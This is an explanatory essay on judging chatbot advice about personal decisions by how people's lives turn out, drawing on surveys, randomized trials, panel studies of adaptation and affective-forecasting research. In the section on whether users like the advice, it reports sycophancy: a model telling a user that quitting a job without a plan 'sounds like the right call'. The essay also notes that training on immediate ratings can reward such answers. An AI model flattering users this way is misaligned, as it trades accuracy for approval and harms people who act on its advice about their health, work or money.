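# Measuring the long-run effects of AI advice on personal life decisions

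## What it means to judge advice by how life turns out

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude now give people advice on their health, work, relationships and money. The long-run effect of this advice is the difference it makes to a person's life weeks, months or years after the decision. Companies and researchers have more often measured how helpful people found the advice when they received it, which is quicker and cheaper. Work on the long-run effect draws on the psychology of how people forecast and remember their feelings, randomized trials in medicine and economics, and decades of follow-up studies of human advisers.

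### One decision at four moments

Suppose Ruth, who is 41, keeps the accounts of a building firm and wants to leave to work for herself. She describes her situation to a chatbot and asks whether she should resign. The chatbot discusses her savings and her reasons, and recommends that she hand in her notice in the spring, once she has two clients. Ruth finds the answer clear and kind, and presses the thumbs-up button. Her thumbs-up is an immediate rating, which is what a person says about advice when they receive it or just after.

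She resigns eleven weeks later. By then she has talked to her sister, quarrelled with her manager and found one client, not two. The chat may have influenced her decision, or it may only have given her words for something she would have done anyway, and she could not say with much confidence which it was.

Her first months go badly. The client pays late, she sleeps poorly and she misses her colleagues. If someone asked her in the third month to rate the advice again, she would give it a low mark. Four years later, she has steady work, earns a little less than she did at the firm, and rates her life 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. On the evening of the chat she would have said 6. Psychologists call this overall judgment a life evaluation. It is a common measure of later wellbeing, which means how a person's life is going weeks to years after a decision.

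The advice Ruth got looked good when she rated it, bad in the third month, and good again in the fourth year. The pattern could be different for other people in her position. A man who gets the same recommendation may rate it highly and enjoy a summer of freedom, but have little saved at 45 and no way back into his trade. A user whose chatbot recommends waiting a year may mark the answer as useless and stay on resentfully, but later be glad they waited.

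Some people consult chatbots about personal decisions. Newsday describes Scott Criqui, a human resources executive in the Kansas City area, who made an AI "personal coach" by uploading a statement of his values and the results of personality assessments. He checks big decisions against it, but wonders whether he relies on it too much.

### How many people ask

The most detailed count of what people ask comes from Anthropic's own records of conversations with Claude, the AI it develops. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. An automatic classifier found 37,657 conversations, roughly 6%, in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, rather than for facts or general opinions. Health and wellness made up 27% of these, career questions like Ruth's 26%,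 relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. Some questions carried high stakes, including those about medication doses, infant care, immigration and credit card debt. Some people wrote that they had turned to an AI because they could not reach or afford a professional.

Estimating how many people ask AI for personal advice takes a survey, because Claude's users are not representative of the public and a share of conversations is not a share of people. Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, report a survey that YouGov carried out for Elon University in May 2026. It classed 27% of American adults who use the internet as "AI companion users", a broad label that included anyone who used a chatbot for amusement. Only 38% of this group, or about one in ten internet-using adults, had asked for advice on personal matters in the previous six months. The Imagining the Digital Future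 Center's report on the same survey, also titled *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), says that 41% of these users had used a chatbot to explore major financial questions, 39% to think about career or education, and 31% to deal with major family issues.

Other surveys give broadly similar figures, and the differences come largely from how the questions are worded. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 10% of American adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 20% used them for medical advice. Ipsos (2025) found that 18% of online British adults had ever used AI for advice about personal problems. More people will say yes to a question about "ever" than to one about the past six months.

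### Why there is no answer key

An accountant can check a tax return that a chatbot prepares for Ruth, but nobody can check its advice to resign in the same way, because nobody can observe how her life would have gone had she stayed at the firm. Her life evaluation four years later might have been 5 or 9. Researchers call this unobserved outcome the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same person under the other choice, or without the advice. Comparing Ruth's life with the one she would have had if she stayed gives the effect of resigning, while comparing it with the one she would have had without the chat gives the effect of the chat. If she would have resigned anyway, the chat may have changed nothing.

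The obvious substitutes for the counterfactual do not work well. If we compare Ruth at 45 with Ruth at 41, we attribute to her resignation everything else that happened in those four years, such as a child leaving home or a parent recovering from an illness. Colleagues who stayed are also a poor comparison, because they had reasons to stay and may have liked the job more than she did. Anthropic concedes that chat transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead, and proposes interviewing users later. Researchers could learn from those interviews what people did next, but little about how their lives would have gone had they chosen differently.

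The result also arrives late. By Ruth's fourth year, the model that advised her will probably be out of service, and the result will be useful only if some of it applies to later models. Anthropic's April 2026 post covers conversations from March and April of that year, and it already reports tests of two newer models. A shorter study would give results sooner, but in Ruth's case one that stopped at three months would have reached the wrong conclusion.

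People may also disagree about what counts as turning out well. Ruth is content with an 8 and a smaller income. Her husband, who had relied on the larger income, may see it differently, and a pension adviser would point to four years of missing contributions. Leaving may also have made Ruth care less about money, in which case the decision changed the standard she judges it by. Measurement can't settle these disagreements, so researchers can only say in advance which outcomes they will count, and for whom.

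How one person's life turns out reflects luck as much as judgment. If Ruth's one client had gone bankrupt in the first month, the advice would have been no worse. This is a good reason not to grade a chatbot on anecdotes, happy or unhappy. Luck is much less of a problem when thousands of people receive the same kind of advice, because good and bad luck then largely cancel out.

### A small trial in numbers

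Comparing groups also offers a way around the missing counterfactual. In a randomized trial, researchers decide by lot who receives the advice. Because the assignment is random, the two groups start out alike on average in savings, temperament and everything else, including things nobody measured. Researchers can then use the outcomes of the group without the advice to estimate what would have happened to the other group without it.

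Suppose 1,000 people are thinking of leaving their jobs. Researchers choose half of them at random, offer those people a session with an AI adviser, and contact all 1,000 a year later.

| | Offered the session | Not offered |
|---|---|---|
| People | 500 | 500 |
| Left their job | 200 (40%) | 150 (30%) |
| Average life evaluation (0 to 10) | 6.6 | 6.5 |

The intention-to-treat effect is the average difference caused by the offer, here 6.6 minus 6.5, or 0.1 points. It includes people who skipped the session or ignored what they read there. Leaving them out would mean the lottery no longer made the groups comparable, because people who attend and act on what they read differ from people who don't.

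Suppose that within the offered group, people who left their jobs average 7.5 and people who stayed average 6.0. Leaving may not have caused the 1.5-point difference, because those who left may have been the ones with savings and a better job lined up. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had the same problem in a trial for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Participants who followed a chatbot's advice reported larger gains in wellbeing than those who did not, but the researchers warned that people already set on changing their lives might be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

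The lottery allows a sounder estimate. The offer raised the share who left by 10 percentage points, so if the whole 0.1-point difference came from those extra leavers, leaving changed their life evaluation by 0.1 divided by 0.10, or 1 point. This is the effect of following, meaning the difference that acting on advice makes for people who act only if they receive it. The estimate doesn't cover people who would have left anyway or people no advice would have persuaded. It also assumes that the session discouraged nobody from leaving and affected lives only by changing who left. The second assumption is doubtful for real advice, since a good conversation might help someone negotiate shorter hours and stay.

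Whether 0.1 or 1 point is a lot depends on how much people's life evaluations already differ. The standard deviation (SD) measures that spread, and researchers express effects in SDs to compare studies that use different scales. If life evaluations in this group have an SD of 2 points and follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people are within 2 points of the average. The intention-to-treat effect is then 0.05 SD, which would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 52nd percentile. The effect of following the advice is 0.5 SD, which would move the same person to about the 69th percentile. With only 500 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.05 SD in either direction about four times in ten.

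### What chatbots learn from ratings

Immediate ratings also matter outside research, because similar judgments help shape the models. In preference training, developers adjust an AI model towards the answers that people, or models imitating them, rate more highly. In a common version, the model writes two answers to the same question and a rater picks the better one. From many of these choices, the developers fit a second model that gives any answer a score, *r*, chosen so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). An answer that scores one point higher than the other should be preferred about 73% of the time. The developers then adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely, and the whole procedure takes place at the first of Ruth's four moments.

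Raters can judge advice by a standard other than whether it pleases the user. To improve Claude's advice on relationships, Anthropic had the model write two responses to each of a set of invented scenarios, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's written account of how Claude should behave. Under a written standard, an unwelcome answer can score well even if a user would have marked it down. However, the grade is based only on the text, not on what a person who followed the advice would have gone on to do.

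### Accurate, liked, followed, helpful

Much of the confusion about AI advice comes from using evidence about one question to answer another. Experts can check whether what Ruth's chatbot wrote about notice periods and self-employment tax was accurate, and whether the rest of its advice was responsible. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, the researchers trained an automatic filter for harmful advice on judgments from clinicians, occupational coaches and family counsellors. A manual review of the messages it flagged put the potentially harmful share at 0.09% of everything the chatbot wrote. That low share is reassuring about blunders, but it is not evidence of whether Ruth should have resigned.

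There is plenty of evidence that people like the advice. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that nearly everyone who uses chatbots for health finds the information helpful. In Rainie and Husser's survey for the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 59% of companion users called AI very or moderately helpful for personal decisions, 8% called it unhelpful, and 71% agreed that it gives them good advice. Yet 35% of the same users said their chatbot at times agrees with them too much. The last two shares add up to more than 100%, so some users must hold both views. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In one of Anthropic's examples, a model replies that quitting a job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call", and a user who had already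 decided to quit might well give that reply a thumbs-up.

Following advice means acting on it, and studies usually have to rely on people's own reports that they did. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, 75.6% of participants said they had followed the chatbot's advice when asked two to three weeks after a single 20-minute conversation about health, careers or relationships. So did 59.5% of a comparison group who had only talked with a chatbot about their hobbies. Even people who report truthfully might have done the same thing without the advice, as 150 of the 200 leavers in the invented trial would have.

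Whether the advice helped is the hardest of the four questions to answer because it is the only one that needs a counterfactual. The same trial randomly assigned people to receive personal advice or to chat about hobbies, and it found no difference in wellbeing between the two groups at the follow-up. On Ruth's timeline, that follow-up would have come about two months before she resigned.

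## Ways of measuring later wellbeing

Four years after she left the building firm, Ruth rated her life as a whole 8 out of 10. She might have answered less positively about her income, or about how she felt on the day before the interview. Even if researchers follow up at the right time, their conclusions about her resignation can therefore depend on what they ask.

### Four kinds of measure

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, distinguishes life evaluations like Ruth's 8 from affect, or feelings and moods at a particular time, in its guidelines for the statistical offices that run national surveys (OECD, 2025). Researchers also call affect experienced wellbeing, and the most accurate questions about it cover a short period, such as the past 24 hours. The OECD's third component is eudaimonia, the sense that what one does is worthwhile. Someone can score well on eudaimonia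 even if many hours of their life are unpleasant.

People can also judge a single part of their life, such as their job, partner or health. Other outcomes, including earnings, divorce, illness and death, don't require their judgment because an employer, court, hospital or registrar records them. Income belongs in this group even when people report it themselves, because someone else could check the figure.

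Suppose Daniel, an electrician, leaves a job ten minutes from his flat for one that pays €400 a month more and is an hour away. His answers in the old job and a year into the new one might look like this.

| Measure | Sample question | Old job | New job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life evaluation | How satisfied are you with your life, all things considered? (0 to 10) | 7 | 7 |
| Experienced wellbeing | How stressed did you feel yesterday? (0 to 10, higher is worse) | 3 | 5 |
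| Satisfaction with one domain | How satisfied are you with your job? (0 to 10) | 6 | 7 |
| Satisfaction with another domain | How satisfied are you with your spare time? (0 to 10) | 7 | 4 |
| Outcome others can record | What was your take-home pay last month? | €2,400 | €2,800 |

Someone who saw only Daniel's payslips would call the move a success, and someone who asked about his evenings would call it a mistake.

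Real commuters seem to do slightly worse than Daniel. *Stress That Doesn't Pay* (Stutzer and Frey, 2008) used the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has interviewed the same households repeatedly since 1984, to compare each person's answers when their journey to work was longer and when it was shorter. Standard economic theory predicts that better pay or housing will make up for a long journey, so Stutzer and Frey did not adjust for income, allowing any such compensation to show in the results. People still rated their life satisfaction 0.20 points lower with an hour's journey each way than with none. Their job satisfaction was 0.24 points lower, they were much less satisfied with their spare time, and they were no happier with their homes. Stutzer and Frey estimated that making up for an average journey of 22 minutes would take about €470 more a month, or 35% of average pay, though they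 do not insist on the exact number.

Those data end in 2003. *Take It Easy! How Flexible Work Arrangements Bust the Commuting Life Satisfaction Nexus* (2026) analyzes German employees whose firms relocated between 2003 and 2021. Its title suggests that commuting affects life satisfaction less when work is flexible, so the older average may overstate the effect for people who can choose their hours.

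### What happens in the years after

Daniel's answers would also depend on when someone asked him. Adaptation is the return of wellbeing towards its earlier level after a change in circumstances, and people often fail to foresee it. In 1971 Brickman and Campbell compared life to a "hedonic treadmill", on which circumstances may make no difference in the long run. In 2008 Clark, Diener and colleagues tested this idea in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, using the German panel from 1984 to 2003. Their sample of people aged 16 to 60 included 2,107 marriages, 679 divorces and 2,106 entries into unemployment, with interviews before and after each event.

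For unemployment, they estimated this equation:

LS_it = α_i + β·X_it + θ₀U0_it + θ₁U1_it + … + θ₅U5_it + ε_it

LS is person *i*'s reported life satisfaction in year *t*, and α is that person's own usual level. X stands for other circumstances, such as age, health and income, and ε for everything the model leaves out. U0 equals 1 if the person is in their first year of unemployment and 0 otherwise, U1 does the same for the second year, and U5 covers five years or more. Each θ measures how far people are from their usual level at that stage. The θs would all be about equal if people didn't adapt, and the later ones would fall to zero if people adapted completely. A similar equation covers the years before the event. The results below are in points on the 0 to 10 scale.

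| | Year before | First year | Third year | After five years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage, men | +0.32 | +0.31 | +0.02 | −0.08 |
| Marriage, women | +0.20 | +0.39 | −0.01 | −0.16 |
| Divorce, men | −0.49 | −0.07 | +0.21 | +0.56 |
| Divorce, women | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.30 |
| Unemployment, men | −0.27 | −0.76 | −0.59 | −0.52 |
| Unemployment, women | −0.23 | −0.53 | −0.34 | −0.15 |

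The apparent effect of a life event depends on when wellbeing is measured. Marriage appears to make people happier at first, but almost none of the effect is visible two years later. Divorce appears neutral in the first year and beneficial after five. Unemployment is the exception to people's tendency to return to their usual level of wellbeing, at least for men, who were still about half a point below theirs after five years out of work. The five-year figure for women rests on only 33 observations, because the analysis follows people who stay out of work and few did so for that long.

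The starting point matters as much as the date. Men who divorced had become steadily less satisfied over the four years before the divorce. In the first year after it, their satisfaction was about the same as their usual level, but about 0.4 points higher than in the last year of the marriage. (The 0.4 figure is approximate because Clark and colleagues estimated the years before and after separately.) Neither comparison gives the effect of deciding to divorce, because the men would otherwise have stayed in marriages that might have kept getting worse or might have recovered.

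"Complete adaptation" here means only that the researchers could not detect a remaining effect, and that result can change with the analysis. In a 2006 version of the same paper, Clark and colleagues concluded that adaptation to marriage was incomplete. Richard Lucas, one of the team, found only partial adaptation to divorce when he applied a different statistical model to the German panel. Estimates for bereavement also vary. Clark and colleagues found that losing a husband or wife lowered life satisfaction by a full point in the first year, and that most of the effect had gone after two years. *Resilience, Life Events, and Well-Being During Midlife*, which summarises work by Lucas and colleagues on large panels, reports that recovery takes about seven years and may be incomplete.

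Some of the early evidence for the hedonic treadmill came from studies which found that people with paraplegia were not much less happy than others. Those studies compared different people at one point in time. Clark and colleagues note that people who have spinal injuries may have been happier than average beforehand, if outgoing people take more physical risks. Panel studies, which follow the same people before and after they become disabled, show less adaptation. Lucas and colleagues found that wellbeing fell sharply when people became disabled and recovered slowly, perhaps never fully after a severe disability. Diener and colleagues, in a review quoted in *Were COVID and the Great Recession well-being reducing?*, also concluded that people did not fully adapt to severe disability even after many years.

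People can also appear to adapt on one measure but not on another. *Job displacement and subjective well-being*, an analysis of American time-use surveys, compares people who had lost a job with people who had not. One to two years after the loss, men rated their lives 0.56 points lower than other men did on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best, but their balance of pleasant and unpleasant feelings was no different. Women who had lost a job reported more sadness and stress in the first two years, and the gap then narrowed.

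### When people change how they use the scale

A man who is back at 7 three years after becoming disabled may feel as well as he did before the accident, or he may have changed what he means by 7. The numbers alone cannot separate the two. A simple model makes the problem clearer. Let *h* be how well someone's life is really going by their own lights, and let their answer be *r* = *a* + *h*, where *a* is their habit of answering high or low. The change in their answer between two interviews is then

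r₂ − r₁ = (h₂ − h₁) + (a₂ − a₁)

If people's rating habits are stable, the second bracket is zero, and it doesn't matter that some people rate more generously than others. If a habit drifts, the drift looks exactly like a change in wellbeing. A randomized trial removes drift that affects both groups equally, such as the effect of growing older, but not drift that the advice itself causes. For example, a chatbot that encourages people to count their blessings might raise their ratings by lowering their standards, and one that encourages ambition might do the opposite.

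There is good evidence that self-reports of wellbeing are informative. Stutzer and Frey cite studies in which people who reported high wellbeing smiled more in company, were less likely to die by suicide, and were also rated as happy by friends, relatives and spouses. These findings support comparisons between people, but they are weaker evidence that a rating of 7 means the same thing to one person ten years later.

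The step from 4 to 5 may also not equal the step from 7 to 8. Clark and colleagues checked whether this mattered by sorting answers into two groups, 0 to 7 and 8 to 10, and found very similar patterns. But this test cannot rule out drift in standards, because someone whose standards slipped could still cross from 7 to 8.

The OECD accepts that people use rating scales differently, but regards their ratings as meaningful for policy. It cites work by Benjamin and colleagues (2023) on handling these differences without discarding the data. This view seems reasonable for comparisons of large groups. In a trial of advice, researchers could ask everyone to rate the same written description of a stranger's life at each interview. If the people who got the advice began to rate the stranger's life higher than the comparison group did, some of the rise in their own scores would probably come from a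 change in how they use the scale.

### Choices that change the chooser

Some decisions alter more than a person's marking habits. The philosopher L. A. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, uses the decision to have a first child to argue that our usual way of making large choices is not rational. Her argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To choose rationally, a person must give each outcome at least a rough value, weigh it by its probability, and take the option with the highest expected value.
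2. People deciding whether to have a child usually base those values on what they think each life would be like for them.
3. Nobody can know what having their own child is like until they have one.
4. They therefore cannot assign the values, and a choice made on this basis is not rational, whether they have the child or not.

Paul supports the third premise with Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees red, she learns what it is like. Until then she could not have said whether she would find it joyful or frightening, and Paul thinks a prospective parent is in the same position. Rules for choosing under ignorance, such as picking the option with the least bad worst outcome, don't help, because they still require values for the outcomes, even though they don't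 require probabilities. Paul's conclusion applies only to choices made by imagining what parenthood would be like, and she sets moral reasons aside.

Parenthood may also replace a person's core preferences, which is a bigger problem for measuring how decisions turn out. Suppose a woman who lives for her research would rate life without a child at 8 and life with one at 5. She has a child, comes to care about different things, and now rates her life at 9 and the childless alternative at 4. Before the birth she would have called having a child a mistake, but now she calls it the best decision she ever made. If she had stayed childless, she might have kept rating that life at 8 and been just as sure she was right. Neither judgment is neutral, because staying childless would have preserved the values behind the first, and having a child produced the values behind the second. Randomization does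 not solve this, because a trial could show that parents score higher on average than people who remained childless, but the two groups might be using different standards.

Several philosophers reject the third premise. Krishnamurthy, in *We Can Make Rational Decisions to Have a Child*, argues that similar experiences tell us a good deal about parenthood, and Elizabeth Harman gives the example of helping to raise a much younger sibling. Sharadin (2015) points to foreseeable parts of parenthood, such as lost sleep and lost money, which many people have already experienced. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Paul replies that someone whose earlier experience was close enough has already been through the transformation. This reply protects the premise, but the argument may then apply to fewer prospective parents than it first seemed to.

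Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa reply that people can know an outcome's value without knowing what it is like. For example, if everyone who looks into a mystery box is glad they did, it is rational to look. Paul objects that someone who chooses this way relies on other people's values, when such a personal decision should rest on their own. Sarah Moss points out that even if half of mothers describe childbirth as miraculous, a woman cannot assume her own chance of doing so is 50% unless she can rule out belonging to a group whose chance is much lower.

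These replies leave open whose values should count once values change. Richard Pettigrew proposes counting those of a person's past, present and future selves. He would estimate from other people's experience how the person's preferences are likely to shift, then choose the option that does best on a weighted combination of what all these selves value. Rachael Briggs would give weight to the preferences a person actually comes to have, without favouring those they hold now. Paul objects that Pettigrew's method treats one's future self as a stranger whose interests must be balanced against one's own. The method also requires a common scale for the two selves, which brings back the problem of what each means by a rating of 7.

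The German panel records how parents rate their lives by the standards they hold at the time. Clark and colleagues found that women's ratings were 0.18 points above their usual level in the first year after a birth, while men's barely changed. By the third year, ratings were below their usual level by 0.20 points for women and 0.16 for men, and after five years or more the researchers could detect no difference. To also judge the outcome by the standards people held before the birth, researchers would have to ask them beforehand what they wanted from the next ten years, and later check whether they got it. A woman who had hoped to run her own laboratory by 45 might not be running one and still rate her life at 9.

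## Mistaken forecasts of future happiness

Ruth gave the answer a thumbs-up partly because it was clear and kind, and partly because she approved of the plan, expecting to be happier working for herself than staying at the firm. That second part of her rating was a forecast, and it could be wrong even if she was honest.

Psychologists call predicting one's own future feelings affective forecasting. People are usually right about whether something will feel good or bad. *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) points out that most people know they would enjoy a weekend in Paris more than gallbladder surgery. People are worse at predicting how strong a feeling will be and how long it will last, and the tendency to overestimate both is called the impact bias. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) give the example of buying a new car. Someone who overestimates how much pleasure the car will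 bring, and for how long, might do better to spend the money on something else.

An exaggerated forecast can still lead to the right choice. If Ruth imagined every difference between the two jobs as twice its real size, she would still pick the better one. She could choose wrongly if she exaggerated the good or bad points of one job more than those of the other, or if she had to decide how much income to give up to change jobs.

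### Breakups, tenure and an election

Gilbert and colleagues compared how people expected to feel after an event with how others reported feeling after it happened to them. In their first study, 532 psychology students at the University of Texas rated their general happiness from 1 to 7. The 194 who had never been through a breakup averaged 5.27, and their predictions for two months after one averaged 3.89. But the 36 students whose relationship had ended within the past two months averaged 5.42. Single students were much more accurate about how happy they would be six months into a new relationship. They predicted 5.79, and students in relationships averaged between 5.7 and 5.9.

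The second study was about tenure, the permanent post that an American university grants or refuses an assistant professor after some years. Gilbert and colleagues asked 33 assistant professors at the same university to predict how happy they would be if they were granted tenure and if they were refused it. They also asked 67 former assistant professors, 20 of whom had been refused, how happy they were now.

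| Decision and time since | Predicted happiness (1 to 7) | Reported happiness (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Granted, first five years | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Refused, first five years | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Granted, six to ten years | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| Refused, six to ten years | 4.97 | 5.23 |

The assistant professors expected the tenure decision to make a difference in happiness of about 2.5 points in the first five years, but the reported difference was about 0.5. Only seven people in the study had been refused tenure that recently, so the comparison between 3.42 and 4.71 in the table is shaky. The half-point gap could be due to chance, but with so few people, the study could not rule out a lasting effect of that size.

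Both studies also compared one group's predictions with a different group's reports. Students who dread breakups may cling to their partners, and professors who would be most miserable without tenure may work hardest to get it, so the people who went through these events may have been the ones who minded least. Gilbert and colleagues avoided this problem by following the same people. In 1994 they asked 57 voters leaving a polling station how happy they would be a month after each possible result of the election for governor of Texas, and they reached 25 of them by telephone a month later. Supporters of the losing candidate had predicted 4.07 and reported 5.33, which was no lower than before the vote. But the result rests on very few people, and a favored candidate's defeat is a much smaller event than losing a job.

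The same voters' ratings suggest why people get over bad news faster than they expect. Before the election, voters whose candidate went on to lose rated George W. Bush 2.93 out of 7 as a future governor and expected to think the same if he won. A month after his victory they rated him 3.60, although he had not yet taken office. Gilbert and colleagues use the term "psychological immune system" for the ways people persuade themselves to feel better about a disappointment, and "immune neglect" for the failure to foresee that they will do so. In a laboratory test, they gave students an unflattering personality assessment and told them it came from either a computer program or a team of skilled clinicians. A program's verdict is easier to dismiss, but people asked to predict their reactions did not take this into account.

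Across the first three studies, people overestimated the effect of bad events much more than the effect of good ones. If the same is true when people ask for advice, they may give high ratings to a chatbot that steers them away from a loss they dread, even if they would have recovered from it. A woman who expects to be wretched for years after a separation could find advice to stay very helpful. But not all fears are exaggerated. Men in the German panel were still well below their usual life satisfaction after five years of unemployment, so a chatbot would be wrong to assure everyone who fears losing a job that they will soon feel better.

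### What people notice when they decide

People also expect too much from good things, which coping cannot explain. They do so partly because, when they imagine a change, they think about little else. Wilson and Gilbert describe football fans who imagine how they will feel after a win and forget that they will also be thinking about deadlines at work. The focusing illusion is the broader tendency of people to overestimate how much one feature of life matters because they are thinking about it.

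Schkade and Kahneman (1998), in *Does living in California make people happy?*, asked 1,993 students in the Midwest and Southern California to rate either their own satisfaction with life or that of someone like them in one of the two regions. Students in the two regions were equally satisfied, but those who rated someone else expected Californians to be happier. Their beliefs about climate and cultural opportunities accounted for the expected difference. Californians have better weather, but it matters less to people who live with it than to people comparing the two places. The students were judging someone else's life, as advisers do, so a friend or a career coach may focus on the same conspicuous features of a new life as the person they are advising.

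People may also overestimate how much happier more money would make them. In *Would You Be Happier If You Were Richer?*, Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues (2006) conclude that people with above-average incomes are relatively satisfied with their lives, but barely happier from moment to moment and often more tense. They argue that people exaggerate the importance of income partly because people think of conventional achievements when they evaluate a life. These findings compare richer and poorer people, so they cannot show how a pay rise would affect any one of them, and researchers still disagree about how closely income and mood are linked. DeNoon, reporting on the paper for a general audience, quotes its warning that the illusion may lead people to accept long commutes and give up time with friends. Daniel's move to a better-paid job an hour away fits that description.

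A calculation shows how the illusion can reverse a decision. Suppose Nadia, a dental nurse in Manchester, is tired of the rain and wants to move to Valencia. She scores each part of her life in each city from 0 to 10. She expects her work and home to be equally good in Valencia. The weather would be much better, but she would see less of her sister and her friends. Her overall wellbeing in each city is the weighted sum of its scores.

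| Part of life | Manchester | Valencia | Weight while deciding | Weight in daily life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 6 | 6 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Family and friends | 8 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Home and money | 6 | 6 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Weather | 3 | 9 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| **Overall, while deciding** | **5.3** | **7.2** | | |
| **Overall, in daily life** | **6.55** | **6.15** | | |

Nadia's scores for both cities are correct, and only her weights are wrong. While she is deciding, the move looks like a gain of 1.9 points, but once she lives there it is a loss of 0.4. Moving raises her score for weather by 6, lowers her score for relationships by 2, and changes nothing else, so it is a gain only if the weather matters to her more than a third as much as her relationships.

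If Nadia tells a chatbot about the rain and it answers with a cheerful plan for moving to Spain, she will probably rate the answer highly. A chatbot that asked her to describe an ordinary Tuesday in Valencia, from breakfast to bedtime, might help her more but get a lower rating. Some evidence supports this approach. When college football fans wrote out how they would spend the days after a game, they made less extreme predictions about how the result would affect them.

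### How much of the error comes from the question

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) suspected that researchers had made people look worse at forecasting their happiness than they are. In a typical study, researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general" some time later. When that time comes, they ask how happy people are in general, without mentioning the event. *Accuracy and Artifact* argued that many people take the first question to mean how they will feel when they think about the event. If so, their predictions are about a different feeling from the one they later report.

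To check this, they asked students to imagine that their candidate had just won a presidential election, and then asked how the students had understood the question about their general happiness. Between 75% and 81%, depending on the wording of the options, said they had taken it to be about the election. In another study, students made predictions two weeks before a midterm exam, and 77% of them got a lower grade than they expected. Those who answered the usual question predicted a happiness of 4.42 out of 9 after a disappointing grade but reported 6.36, an error of 1.94 points. A second group, who first answered questions about how they would feel about the grade itself and whether it would affect their overall mood, had an error of only 0.63 points. Their predictions of how they would feel about the grade were close to correct.

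Levine and colleagues also combined the results of 84 earlier studies, which had 9,870 participants in total. When researchers asked about general feelings after a delay, people had overestimated how strongly they would feel by 0.80 standard deviations on average. The average was 0.37 when the later question named the event, and close to zero when researchers asked about the event right after it happened.

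Wilson and Gilbert, two of the psychologists behind the original research, objected in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the analysis omitted many studies that contradicted it, misclassified and miscoded others, and combined conditions designed to produce opposite effects. They also thought that the results of the new experiments had other explanations. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) report in *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that Wilson and Gilbert's recalculation raised the 0.37 to 0.53 and the near-zero figure to 0.50 (0.35 without the most disputed studies). They replied that Wilson and Gilbert had recoded studies selectively, and that the error was still largest for general feelings after a delay.

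The dispute was partly about what counts as "straight after" an event. Wilson and Gilbert wanted to include studies in which people answered a few other questions first, arguing that these people would surely still be thinking about the event. Levine and colleagues tested this with a newspaper article about a child's death. People who had read only a summary rated how bad they expected the full article to make them feel at 4.92 out of 9. Readers of the full article who answered immediately reported 4.33, but those who first watched a neutral two-minute video reported 2.93. Even a short distraction can therefore make an accurate forecast look exaggerated.

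Both sides agree that people overestimate how much an event will change their general wellbeing, which is the point that matters most for life decisions. Levine and colleagues make a good case that the usual method inflates this error, but for students with disappointing grades, clear questions reduced the error and did not remove it. Ruth may have predicted correctly how proud she would feel whenever she thought about her business, but if she expected to think about it all day, she would still have overestimated how much it would improve her general wellbeing.

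Exams and elections are also easier to forget than a new job or a divorce. People may adapt less to a long commute, which they face every morning, than to a single piece of news, and they may exaggerate its effects less. We cannot tell from the studies of students whether this is true.

### Asking someone who has been there

If imagination is unreliable, people could instead ask someone who has already made the choice. *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues, 2009) found that another person's report of an experience predicted people's enjoyment of it better than their own imagination did. A later paper by Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues (2015), subtitled "Asking a stranger can be as good as asking a friend", suggests that the adviser may not need to know them well.

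The figures from the breakup study help to explain how a stranger could do better. Suppose a student is about to go through a breakup and will end up somewhere in the range that the recently separated students reported, with an average of 5.42 and an SD of 1.16. The typical error of the student's own forecast is

error = √(b² + s_f² + s_o² − 2·r·s_f·s_o)

Here *b* is the average exaggeration (5.42 minus 3.89, or 1.53 points), *s_f* is the SD of the forecasts (1.56), *s_o* is the SD of the outcomes (1.16), and *r* is the correlation between them. Levine and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 16 studies that put this correlation at 0.28 on average. With these numbers, the typical error is about 2.3 points. If the student instead used the answer of one recently separated person chosen at random, the error would be 1.6 points, all of it due to differences between people. Using the group's average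 would reduce the error to 1.2. Even if all of the average exaggeration came from how researchers asked the question, the student's own forecast would be only about as accurate as the randomly chosen person's answer.

The calculation assumes that the separated students' reactions are a fair guide to this student's, and the selection problem casts some doubt on that assumption. The result also depends on the event. When Levine and colleagues asked students how they would feel if Barack Obama won the 2008 election, the correlation between their forecasts and later feelings was 0.89, largely because supporters of the two candidates felt so differently. A random stranger's reaction would have been a poor guide for anyone who didn't know how the stranger had voted. The best person to ask is someone who resembles the chooser in ways that affect the outcome. For Nadia, these include savings and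 family ties.

Other people's experience is most useful for conditions that are hard to imagine from the outside. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025), people judging how happy a blind person is tend to imagine themselves going blind. Someone who has been blind for ten years can describe an ordinary week rather than the first week of blindness.

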